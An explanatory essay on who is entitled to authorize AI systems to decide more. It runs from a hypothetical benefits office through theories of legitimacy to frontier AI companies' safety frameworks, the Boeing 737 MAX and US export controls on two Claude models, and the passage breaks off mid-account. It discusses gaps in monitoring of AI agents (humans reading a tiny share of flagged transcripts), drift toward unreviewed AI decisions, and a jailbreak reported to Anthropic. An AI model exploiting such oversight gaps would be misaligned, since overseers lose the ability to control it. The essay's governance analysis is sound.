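# Who is entitled to authorize expansions of AI decision authority

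## What does it mean to authorize an AI system to decide more, and what could entitle someone to do it?

Decision authority is the recognised right to settle a matter so that the result takes effect. A judge has it over bail, and a bank has it over its own loans. For most of the history of computing, software had no such authority. Programs produced scores or forecasts, and people decided what to do about them. Governments now use AI to allocate healthcare and welfare, and companies use it to price insurance and judge creditworthiness. The person who used to decide sometimes only signs off on the result, or is no longer involved. Any step that lets an AI system decide more (a new kind of decision, higher stakes, less human review) expands its decision authority, and enough of these steps amount to a handover of decisions from people to AI systems.

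Authorizing an AI system to decide more makes the expansion permissible only if whoever authorizes it is entitled to do so. The company that built the system, the agency that uses it, a regulator, a legislature, or the people who have to live with the decisions might each claim that entitlement. Political philosophers have argued for centuries about what gives a state the right to rule, but only recently have they asked a similar question about automated decisions. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain that research on such systems has concentrated on whether the decisions are fair and has seldom asked what entitles the people in control to make them.

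### A benefits office and its AI

Suppose an office pays income support under eligibility rules that the legislature wrote and gave it the job of applying. Caseworkers read the applications, check the documents, and grant or refuse them. The office buys an AI system from an outside developer and, over a few years, lets it do more and more.

At first, the system reads an application and proposes an outcome, and a caseworker decides. Amsterdam tried something close to this in a pilot from April to July 2023, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public catalogue of algorithms in government use. A program called Smart Check used 15 data points to label applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee of the city's enforcement department then checked the label.

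Most people would say the agency's management could authorize that, since running an office includes choosing its tools and the legal decision stays with whoever made it before. The developer can vouch for its product, but that doesn't permit anyone to use it on claimants. A data-protection regulator might attach conditions. The legislature and the claimants would normally never hear of it. In Amsterdam, however, citizens took part in developing Smart Check, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. Elected politicians also ended up answering for the tool, although it never decided anything by itself. Two council parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session on how the program worked and how the evaluation had gone, and the following spring council members agreed with the alderman's decision to stop it.

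Next, the office lets the system grant claims on its own, so clear cases are paid in minutes and caseworkers review only the doubtful ones. Most claimants would agree to this, and their agreement might be enough if only their interests were at stake. But the money is public, and paying people who do not qualify breaks the legislature's rules. The agency is therefore more entitled than the claimants to approve this step, provided the legislature left it free to commit funds without an official reviewing each case.

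Then the system starts refusing claims on its own. A wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, and the person who has just lost the income has to spot the error and appeal. The agency's entitlement to authorize this looks weaker, because the legislature gave it the power to refuse on the understanding, probably never written down, that officials would do the refusing. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that a change in the parties to a power relation, or in the power one of them has, creates a new relation that needs its own justification, even if the old one was justified. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) contains a stricter view for decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible consequences: the chain of authorization must end in a human decision-maker, because a system cannot bear responsibility. A rival view is that it is enough for humans to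 write the rules. That is convincing for a program that compares an income with a threshold, but much less so for a learned model whose developers cannot state the rule it applies.

The developer looks like the weakest candidate at every step, yet it may hold a good deal of the practical power. Courts in several US jurisdictions consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the chief executive of the firm behind it could tell the engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another and so shift decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. No individual could have done that before without going through legislatures or courts.

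### Deciding well and having the right to decide

Suppose the director of the benefits office defends the last step by saying that the system is more accurate than the caseworkers, that an outside auditor has confirmed this, and that staff were already following its suggestions. Even if all of this is true, none of it is an authorization.

Accuracy is an ability, and being able to decide well does not entitle anyone to decide for someone else. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a brilliant investor whose friend spends on impulse and likes a gamble. The investor cares about the friend and would manage the friend's money far better, but is still not entitled to take over the friend's accounts.

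The audit is a certification, meaning a finding that a system meets a standard. If the developer had done the audit, it would be self-certification. The auditor can tell the director that the system gets, say, 97 cases in 100 right, but someone else had to decide, as a matter of policy, that 97 was enough and whether a wrongful refusal counts the same as a wrongful payment.

An AI system can influence decisions without having the authority to make them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish recommending an action from executing it, and warn that formal authority is a poor guide to practical influence. A system can sway the person who holds the decision right, and approval that has become routine offers little protection. If a caseworker gets two hundred files a day with a suggested decision on each, the system may be settling most of them even though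 her name is on the letters. When such an office moves to automatic refusals, the outcomes may hardly change, but responsibility for them shifts.

Authorizing a system also does not make it good, and a legislature acting entirely within its rights can put a bad one in charge.

It helps to keep apart the questions that Lazar asks about any exercise of power: whether it serves the right ends, whether the powerful use it in the right way, and whether they are the people with the right to use it. Accuracy and efficiency belong with the manner and the ends. The magistrate who sets bail may be no wiser than the man in the public gallery, and the magistrate is still the one entitled to set it. (Lazar keeps the word "legitimacy" for the manner and calls the right itself "authority". Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the right, which is the more convenient habit.)

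### Acceptance, and approvals that nobody gave

Legitimacy is the moral right to exercise power, and acceptance is whether people in fact put up with that power. Sociologists often use "legitimacy" for both, following Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief in its legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes both usages. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) follows Weber in treating legitimacy as a matter of recognition. It focuses on the risk that people will stop believing in decisions that come without reasons, identifiable authors or any means of appeal.

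Belief matters, if only because an institution has trouble operating when nobody believes in it, but people can believe wrongly. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect automated systems to mislead the public more than most institutions do, because the systems look objective, their owners keep the workings secret, and people seldom re-examine something they deal with regularly.

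It also matters whose acceptance counts. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for faster benefit decisions. The general public tolerated modest losses. Claimants were less willing to accept AI in welfare at all, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness even when paid for guessing right. An office that polled the whole population would have found more support for its system than existed among the people it was going to judge. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of the same research, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and left the basic rejection in place.

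An AI system's decision authority often expands through drift, without anyone approving it. In the benefits office, caseworkers overrule the system in a fifth of cases in the first year and in almost none by the fourth. Two of them retire and the office does not replace them. By then, refusals normally go out without anyone reading them, though no meeting minutes record a decision to allow this. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the end point of drift as an organisation that keeps its legal authority and its physical access to the off switch but has no workable way to do the job without the system.

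Silence sometimes counts as consent, as when a chairman proposes a meeting time, asks for objections and hears none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the conditions that the philosopher A. John Simmons attached to such cases: everyone understands that silence means yes, it is clear when and how to object, and objecting is not too burdensome. A gradual drift toward more AI decision authority fails this test because nobody asked for objections. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer added that the person making the proposal must have standing to make it. If a window washer came in through the boardroom window and made the chairman's proposal, the board's silence would mean nothing. The encyclopedia's reply is that where no authority exists yet, anyone may make a proposal and silence might validate it. That could rescue tacit consent for people founding a state, but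 it doesn't apply to a benefits office, which already has a legislature above it.

### Competence

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz still offers a defence of the director's appeal to accuracy. He held that authority exists to serve the people under it. The normal way to show that someone has authority over a person, he argued, is to show that she would act better on the reasons she already has by treating that someone's directives as binding than by working things out herself. Raz called this the "normal justification thesis". He also held that directives must rest on reasons that already apply to the subject, and that they replace those reasons in her deliberation, whereas advice is one more consideration to weigh. Citizens, for instance, already have reason to pay a fair share towards common goods, and a tax authority works out what the share is.

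Raz's thesis fits the caseworker in the benefits office rather well. She has reason to pay the people who qualify and turn away those who do not. If she does this more reliably by following the system, then by Raz's test its outputs bind her, at least in the kinds of case where that is true. Authority on his account varies by person and subject, so a colleague with thirty years' experience might not be bound at all. The claimant's position is odder, because the decision determines his income but does not guide his conduct.

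The philosopher Stephen Darwall made the best-known objection to Raz's account. A client may well do better by obeying her financial adviser, but he cannot demand obedience, and she does not have to answer to him for ignoring his advice. Raz replied that he was explaining only the power to impose a duty, not a ruler's right to rule, under which subjects would owe him obedience. His account also includes a proviso, the independence condition, which excludes authority over matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Even if government psychologists could choose a man's friends better than he does, he should still choose them himself. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, traces the proviso to the value Raz placed on people being part authors of their own lives.

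The proviso handles friendships well, and perhaps savings, but it does little for the claimant, because whether he meets the income test is nobody's personal project. In public administration, the competence ground therefore has to face a harder case, which Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams. George hates the Nazis, who offer him the job of running a chemical weapons factory. He accepts, correctly believing that he will run it worse than anyone else they could find. George now serves his own reasons best by following Nazi orders, so the thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Defenders respond by adding conditions, such as that an authority must be trustworthy and must acknowledge the responsibility that comes with its power. These conditions are sensible, but by adding them defenders concede that competence was not enough, which is roughly what the democratic theorists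 Robert Dahl and David Estlund have argued against rule by experts.

### Consent

The most common moderate criticism of Raz is that political authority requires a bond between rulers and ruled that competence cannot create. Raz took this criticism seriously and considered in *The Problem of Authority* whether consent might be that bond. Kirby explains that in Raz's own theory, however, consent can at most legitimize an authority that already nearly passes the theory's main test.

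Followers of John Locke hold that no one is by nature subject to another person's commands, so only a person's own consent can make her subject to them. Much private power rests on this principle. Stone and Mittelstadt apply the standard for consent used in law and medicine, which requires that the person know enough about what she is agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. The benefits office meets neither condition. A claimant may not know that an AI is involved, could hardly assess it if she did, and has no other benefits office to go to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that if consent is what makes power legitimate, poor people will most often live under illegitimate systems, because they have the fewest alternatives.

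Consent can be binding even when the alternative is harsh. People who buy health insurance for fear of ruin are bound by their agreement, as are soldiers who surrender on terms. That answers the complaint about pressure, but it doesn't help the claimant whom nobody asked. The office could do better by offering a human caseworker, with no longer wait, to anyone who wants one. A claimant who then picked the quick route would have agreed to something. Stone and Mittelstadt accept consent to this extent, for low-stakes systems.

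Even so, her agreement covers only her, and her file may help train the model used to judge the next applicant. Lazar makes the same point about digital platforms, where the data one user shares lets a company draw conclusions about people who never signed up.

### A mandate from voters and the law

Income support could not run if every taxpayer and claimant held a veto. People disagree about what is fair, but one arrangement has to apply to all of them, and the democratic solution is to decide by a procedure that gives each person equal influence. Anyone who defies the result claims a larger say than their neighbours. Agencies get their powers through this kind of procedure. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes US administrative law as starting from the premise that Congress can create agencies and empower them to make rules and decide cases in pursuit of objectives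 Congress specifies. Lazar distinguishes public bodies, which act in the community's name, from companies that do public work on its behalf and companies that only operate with its permission. A benefits office acts in the community's name, so an unbroken chain of authorization has to connect the voters to each decision to refuse a claim.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider whether reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept might replace a vote, an approach John Rawls laid out for constitutional fundamentals. They find that it cannot settle particular questions. For example, reasonable people will disagree about how many wrongful refusals an office should tolerate to prevent one wrongful payment, and no shared premise settles the matter.

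*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* argues that legislators can give a democratic mandate without understanding the technology, contrary to the usual objection. Parliaments authorize insurers without setting premiums. They set capital requirements, forbid discrimination, and leave pricing to specialists. A legislature could likewise decide which benefit decisions an AI may make and what appeals must be available, then leave the rest to engineers and officials. A more sociological objection is that rich and well-organised people have more influence on legislatures than benefit claimants do. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this but argue that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democratic authorization still confers some.

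The insurance comparison assumes that the legislature has set the limits. A statute passed decades ago to let "the office" decide claims sets none for AI. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron go further, arguing that legislatures gave agencies power because agencies had expertise, and that officials who cannot explain their own software weaken that justification. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that expertise concerns how decisions are made and could never ground the right to make them. Even on their view, though, a mandate comes with conditions, and an agency that no longer meets them cannot keep relying on the mandate.

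### Having something at stake

The last ground is that those who bear the consequences of a decision should have a say in it, which democratic theorists call the all-affected-interests principle. Majority support does not ensure this, because claimants are seldom a majority. A legislature may authorize automatic refusals in good faith and with large public support, without anyone having listened to the people who lose their income to the errors. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) derives a demanding version of the principle from early modern Reformed political thought. Communities would have standing to consent to a system, contest it or refuse it, and individuals would keep a right to resist one that intrudes on conscience. The survey by Dong and colleagues gives the principle some empirical support, since non-claimants, who would do most of the voting, misread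 what claimants want.

But many people can have a stake in the same decision, and a stake alone doesn't entitle them to make it. Taxpayers have a stake in every grant, and so does the claimant's landlord. Stone and Mittelstadt mention in passing a girl who chooses her own birthday dinner whatever her brother would prefer. The choice is hers even though he has to eat the dinner too. Claimants who approved the rules for their own claims would also be judging their own cases.

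A stake still entitles a person to a hearing beforehand and a real appeal afterwards, but someone with a mandate makes the decision. Those rights matter a great deal. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes a system that classifies benefit claims correctly but lacks legitimacy because the people it classifies cannot challenge the rule. On this view, even an office with a perfect system would need appeals, because they do more than catch mistakes.

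### Being able to tell

Whichever ground one prefers, Lazar also requires that the people subject to a power be able to find out whether its holders use it legitimately and hold it by right. He calls this publicity and thinks it is part of what legitimacy is. He argues by analogy with consent. Consent is doubtful when people don't know what they are agreeing to, and so is authorization. Consent must also be public enough for third parties to know that they should not interfere. And people can withdraw consent, but they can't withdraw a permission they have lost track of.

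Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints a thousand litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. The next morning they start issuing penalties, but none of them can prove they were appointed. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give them authority and failed. A claimant who receives an automatic refusal and cannot learn who permitted the system to issue it is in much the same position as a citizen facing one of those constables.

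In Australia, an automated system known as Robodebt sent thousands of debt notices to people it had wrongly marked as overpaid. It averaged people's incomes by a rule that, according to Lazar, the law had ruled out in the 1990s. The errors fell hardest on those least able to pay, and a class action against the federal government followed. Lazar takes the case to show why explanations are useful, since explaining how the system reached its decisions exposed a rule it should never have applied.

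A reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that the right people authorized the system and that it applies the rules it should. The standard doesn't require explaining the model to every claimant. Where openness would help people cheat, as it might with fraud checks, Lazar would have the office explain itself to elected representatives in private.

Critics reply that human caseworkers are opaque too, and that patients willingly take drugs whose workings nobody understands. Lazar answers that an office can always state which procedure it followed, on what evidence and under whose authority, even if nobody can know what the caseworker was thinking. Drugs have been shown to work in trials, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Neither condition is guaranteed in a benefits office. A later review can often establish whether a claimant qualified, so accuracy is at least measurable,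 but an office that saves money with each refusal has somewhat different interests from the claimant's. Even Raz, in the passage that Kirby examines, wrote that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, though Kirby finds other parts of Raz's work that suggest the opposite.

### Legitimacy before benefits

The director also has a business case: quicker payments, lower costs and fewer errors. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people should assess a system's legitimacy before discussing such benefits, because debating whether it is fair or efficient already treats its owner as entitled to run it. They cite a trial in which the British government put a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website to answer the public's questions. The assistant may have been more convenient, but it also placed OpenAI between citizens and their government, and Stone and Mittelstadt think someone should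 have justified that first.

Benefits can still sometimes outweigh a lack of legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt grant that the apartheid government, which had no right to rule South Africa, was right to enforce the law against murder. Lazar likewise allows that a sufficiently important end can excuse power without authority. The question of legitimacy comes first, and even when using illegitimate power is permissible, the power remains illegitimate and still needs a remedy. Delay also harms people, and claimants who wait eight weeks for a caseworker could fairly ask why the question of legitimacy has to come first. The best answer is probably that the agency's existing powers need no new justification, so it can keep improving the work it already has the right to do while someone settles whether the system may refuse people.

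An authorizer cannot grant authority it does not hold, so who can authorize an AI system to decide more depends on what authority each candidate has. In Locke's social contract, individuals transfer to the state authority they already hold, so the contract cannot create powers they never had, such as a power to enslave. Lazar says of digital consent that "we ourselves lack authority to sign others up" to bear its burdens. The developer of the benefits system has no authority over anybody's claim, so its approval can certify only the product. A claimant can agree only on her own behalf. The agency can delegate the power to refuse claims only to the extent, and on the terms, that the legislature granted it. If those terms require an official's judgment, the director cannot waive that requirement.

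## Can AI developers approve their own systems?

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, are better placed to approve an expansion than the developer of the benefits system was, because they also use new models for their own research, often before any customer sees them. A company can normally decide how to do its own work, but a mistake in this work could hurt people who have nothing to do with the company.

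### Who signs today

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under it, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models and safeguards every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Both must approve a report beforehand only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds relatively little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

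Models that stay inside the company face a looser timetable. Anthropic can start using one between Risk Reports and review in the next report whether that decision was reasonable. If the company concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy names no separate approver for reducing the oversight of AI agents, such as by letting them run with fewer checks. The Officer's general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions might cover such changes, but the Officer also interprets the policy.

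Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. The board can reverse that decision, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release over safety concerns. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) once a model reaches certain danger thresholds. It leaves the decision to an "appropriate" governance body inside the company, without identifying which official signs. Neither framework requires separate approval for reducing oversight.

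California and New York now require such frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would do so federally, but the companies still write the frameworks themselves.

### A promise withdrawn and a delay announced

GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

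Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise a pause is optional, and in April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The argument about rivals is serious. But the old promise limited what the signatories could approve, and the company can remove such a limit whenever it wants, since the chief executive and the Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

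Anthropic has judged its own breach of a safety rule and then relaxed the rule. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found several lapses, which its policy page still records (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It deserves credit for publishing this.

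In November 2026 Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had chosen to delay pretraining its next model (the long first phase of training) by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also holding back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The 14-day wait bears most directly on decision authority, because it puts a delay between having a new model and letting that model help build its successor.

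Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. Whatever the size of the effect, Anthropic can shorten the delay as freely as it imposed it.

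### What the companies are handing over

AI companies' internal decisions matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe this shift in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies. They divide it into work, review and decision-making, and consider it complete when no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes any of the research and development.

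AI developers have gone furthest in handing work over to AI. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of agent labour for every day of human labour.

Other AI systems now also do most of the work of reviewing what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people see at most about 0.0001% of the activity. From OpenAI's reports, they infer a share of 0.001% to 0.01%. Most of this activity is presumably routine, so reading a tiny share could be enough if the monitors picked the right transcripts. But monitors have gaps, and neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

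Decision-making has shifted to AI systems the least. The Apollo researchers separate direction-setting, which means choosing research questions and experiments, from authorization. They reserve authorization for go/no-go decisions where a mistake would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as approving a costly training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. The distinction is useful because an agent could set a project's direction for months without authorizing anything in this sense, and would already have determined the options by the time a person had to say yes or no. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the company described setting the direction as the only meaningful role left to a human.

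The paper reports that AI now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. The 26% figure, for August, matches Anthropic's published measurements. On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. Anthropic also reports that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. Pistillo and colleagues give the definition in a footnote, but their summary takes the 26% to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to AI agents. The figure can't show that because it measures work, perhaps with some direction-setting mixed in. The paper also acknowledges that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at each type of task, not how much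 they lead, so there is no second company to compare.

Even with that correction, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months leaves little time to decide which approvals must stay with people. The paper proposes that each company list the decisions it will never delegate, such as large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns, and report every time an agent makes one anyway. Companies would also show that human approvers use their own judgment, for instance by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the approvers reject. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, without saying which.

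A list like this would guard against the kind of drift that happened at the benefits office, because someone would have to report any unapproved change as a breach. But the company writes the list and can amend it, as Anthropic amended its promise to pause. Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government standards body set the reporting standard and that independent assessors examine what companies report. That would let officials see the handover but not refuse it.

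### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers know their systems best because they have the records of training and failed experiments, which outsiders have to request. Anthropic concedes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own, so an outside approver would have to learn the job while doing it.

Developers can also act quickly. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. That may be too slow for an agent working at machine speed, but no licensing authority would have acted nearly as fast.

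Developers also have practical control, since only the company running a model can halt its training or cut off its access. An outside decision therefore takes effect only if the company carries it out. Amodei adds that recruits choose employers partly for their safety practices, so rivals copy the good ones, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". There is some evidence for this, since company frameworks became a foundation for California's and New York's AI laws and for the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI.

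These advantages support leaving developers free to stop, but they don't give developers a right to impose risks on other people. A company needs nobody's permission to halt its own training run, because halting it takes nothing from outsiders that they were entitled to. Letting an AI system decide more can expose outsiders to harm they never agreed to. Developers therefore have a strong claim to refuse an expansion but a much weaker claim to approve one, unless it is a routine internal step whose failure would stay inside the company.

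### The case against

The executive who approves an expansion of AI authority also benefits from it. A more capable model brings in revenue, and less oversight speeds up the company's own research. A research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and when AI does most of the work, that stage is human approval. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.

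Competition makes this worse. Companies expect that models which help build their successors will turn an early lead into a lasting one, so each week of caution looks like a disadvantage. Anthropic was fairly open about this pressure when it explained why it dropped its promise to pause. An executive who sincerely believes that stopping would let someone worse take the lead is still a poor choice to decide when to refuse approval.

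Public bodies can have the same conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed it until Congress split the two jobs in the 1970s.

The company also controls the evidence. It chooses the tests, runs them, decides which results to publish and often wrote the threshold for judging them. Self-certification can still be honest, but nobody outside the company can tell when it is.

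### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company under commercial pressure helps certify its own aircraft. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate parts of aircraft certification to qualified private persons. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing ran a unit of its own employees who checked designs against the safety rules on the agency's behalf. The unit had about 1,500 people, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it. The FAA itself made the final decision to certify the 737 MAX in March 2017, but it relied on findings by Boeing's staff and on information that Boeing had chosen to pass on.

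The MAX carried new software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. False readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic. Certification assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the test result, but the agency did not learn of it. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In January 2021,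 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

Boeing had a clear commercial motive. It was racing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if regulators required simulator training for the MAX. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in the certification unit said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

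Congress reformed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit and assign its own safety advisers to them. Supervisors who interfere with unit members face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024, however, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against unit members.

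Aviation had a very good safety record during decades of delegated certification, so the MAX does not prove that companies can never check their own products. Delegation works tolerably where the standards are mature and the regulator understands the technology well enough to notice what is missing. It failed on a novel system whose maker had reasons to play down the novelty. Frontier AI companies work almost entirely with novel systems, and their standards are young. Anthropic's policy includes some of the same protections as the 2020 reform, such as anonymous reporting of breaches, a ban on retaliation and the release of unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. But its Responsible Scaling Officer acts for Anthropic, whereas Boeing's certification staff acted for a public agency that could refuse to certify the aircraft.

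### Outside review by invitation

Companies can answer part of this objection by letting outsiders assess them. The most extensive such assessment so far is of Anthropic, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. The team examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

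The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as crossed when the pace of progress doubles, plausibly in substantial part because of AI, and the trend points to further acceleration. Its public August Risk Report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version allowed that the speed-up might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*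 (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The visit produced a real disagreement, which is the best argument for having outsiders in at all, but the public could make only limited use of it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, since publishing a method for faster AI research would make everyone less safe. But a company would give the same reason if the material were merely embarrassing, and readers have to take METR's word for which it was. METR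 had secured the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety dropped out of the assessment's scope midway.

A critical external review does not block a decision either. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it cited a staff survey that was too weak to support much of a conclusion about the overall risk. Under the policy, external reviewers publish their objections, and the chief executive and the Officer still decide. METR had the kind of private access that Lazar would give elected representatives, but no voter or legislature had appointed it. Its findings are a form of certification, which METR is better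 placed to provide than Anthropic is.

The policy requires external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the automated-research threshold, and when the Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges the public version significantly redacted. The Trust can also ask for a review on its own initiative. Anthropic has revised the threshold's wording twice since February and says the threshold has proven difficult to define precisely.

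Amodei now wants evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 statement, backs similar steps. These evaluators would probably learn much more than a visiting team can, but that access wouldn't give them the power to stop the company.

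## Who outside a frontier AI company can approve or stop its next step?

The US government has shown that it can stop Anthropic, which outside evaluators cannot do. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released two new models, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them, and the company took both offline worldwide that night. This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

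### How two models went offline

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a federal review of up to a month for the most advanced models before their public release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

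Accounts differ on whether the government had approved Fable. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it had explicit approval, while administration officials complain that the company failed to "honor" the executive order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody objected. A lack of objection is not necessarily approval, and Anthropic did not need approval because the review was voluntary.

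The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. They suggested that he raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

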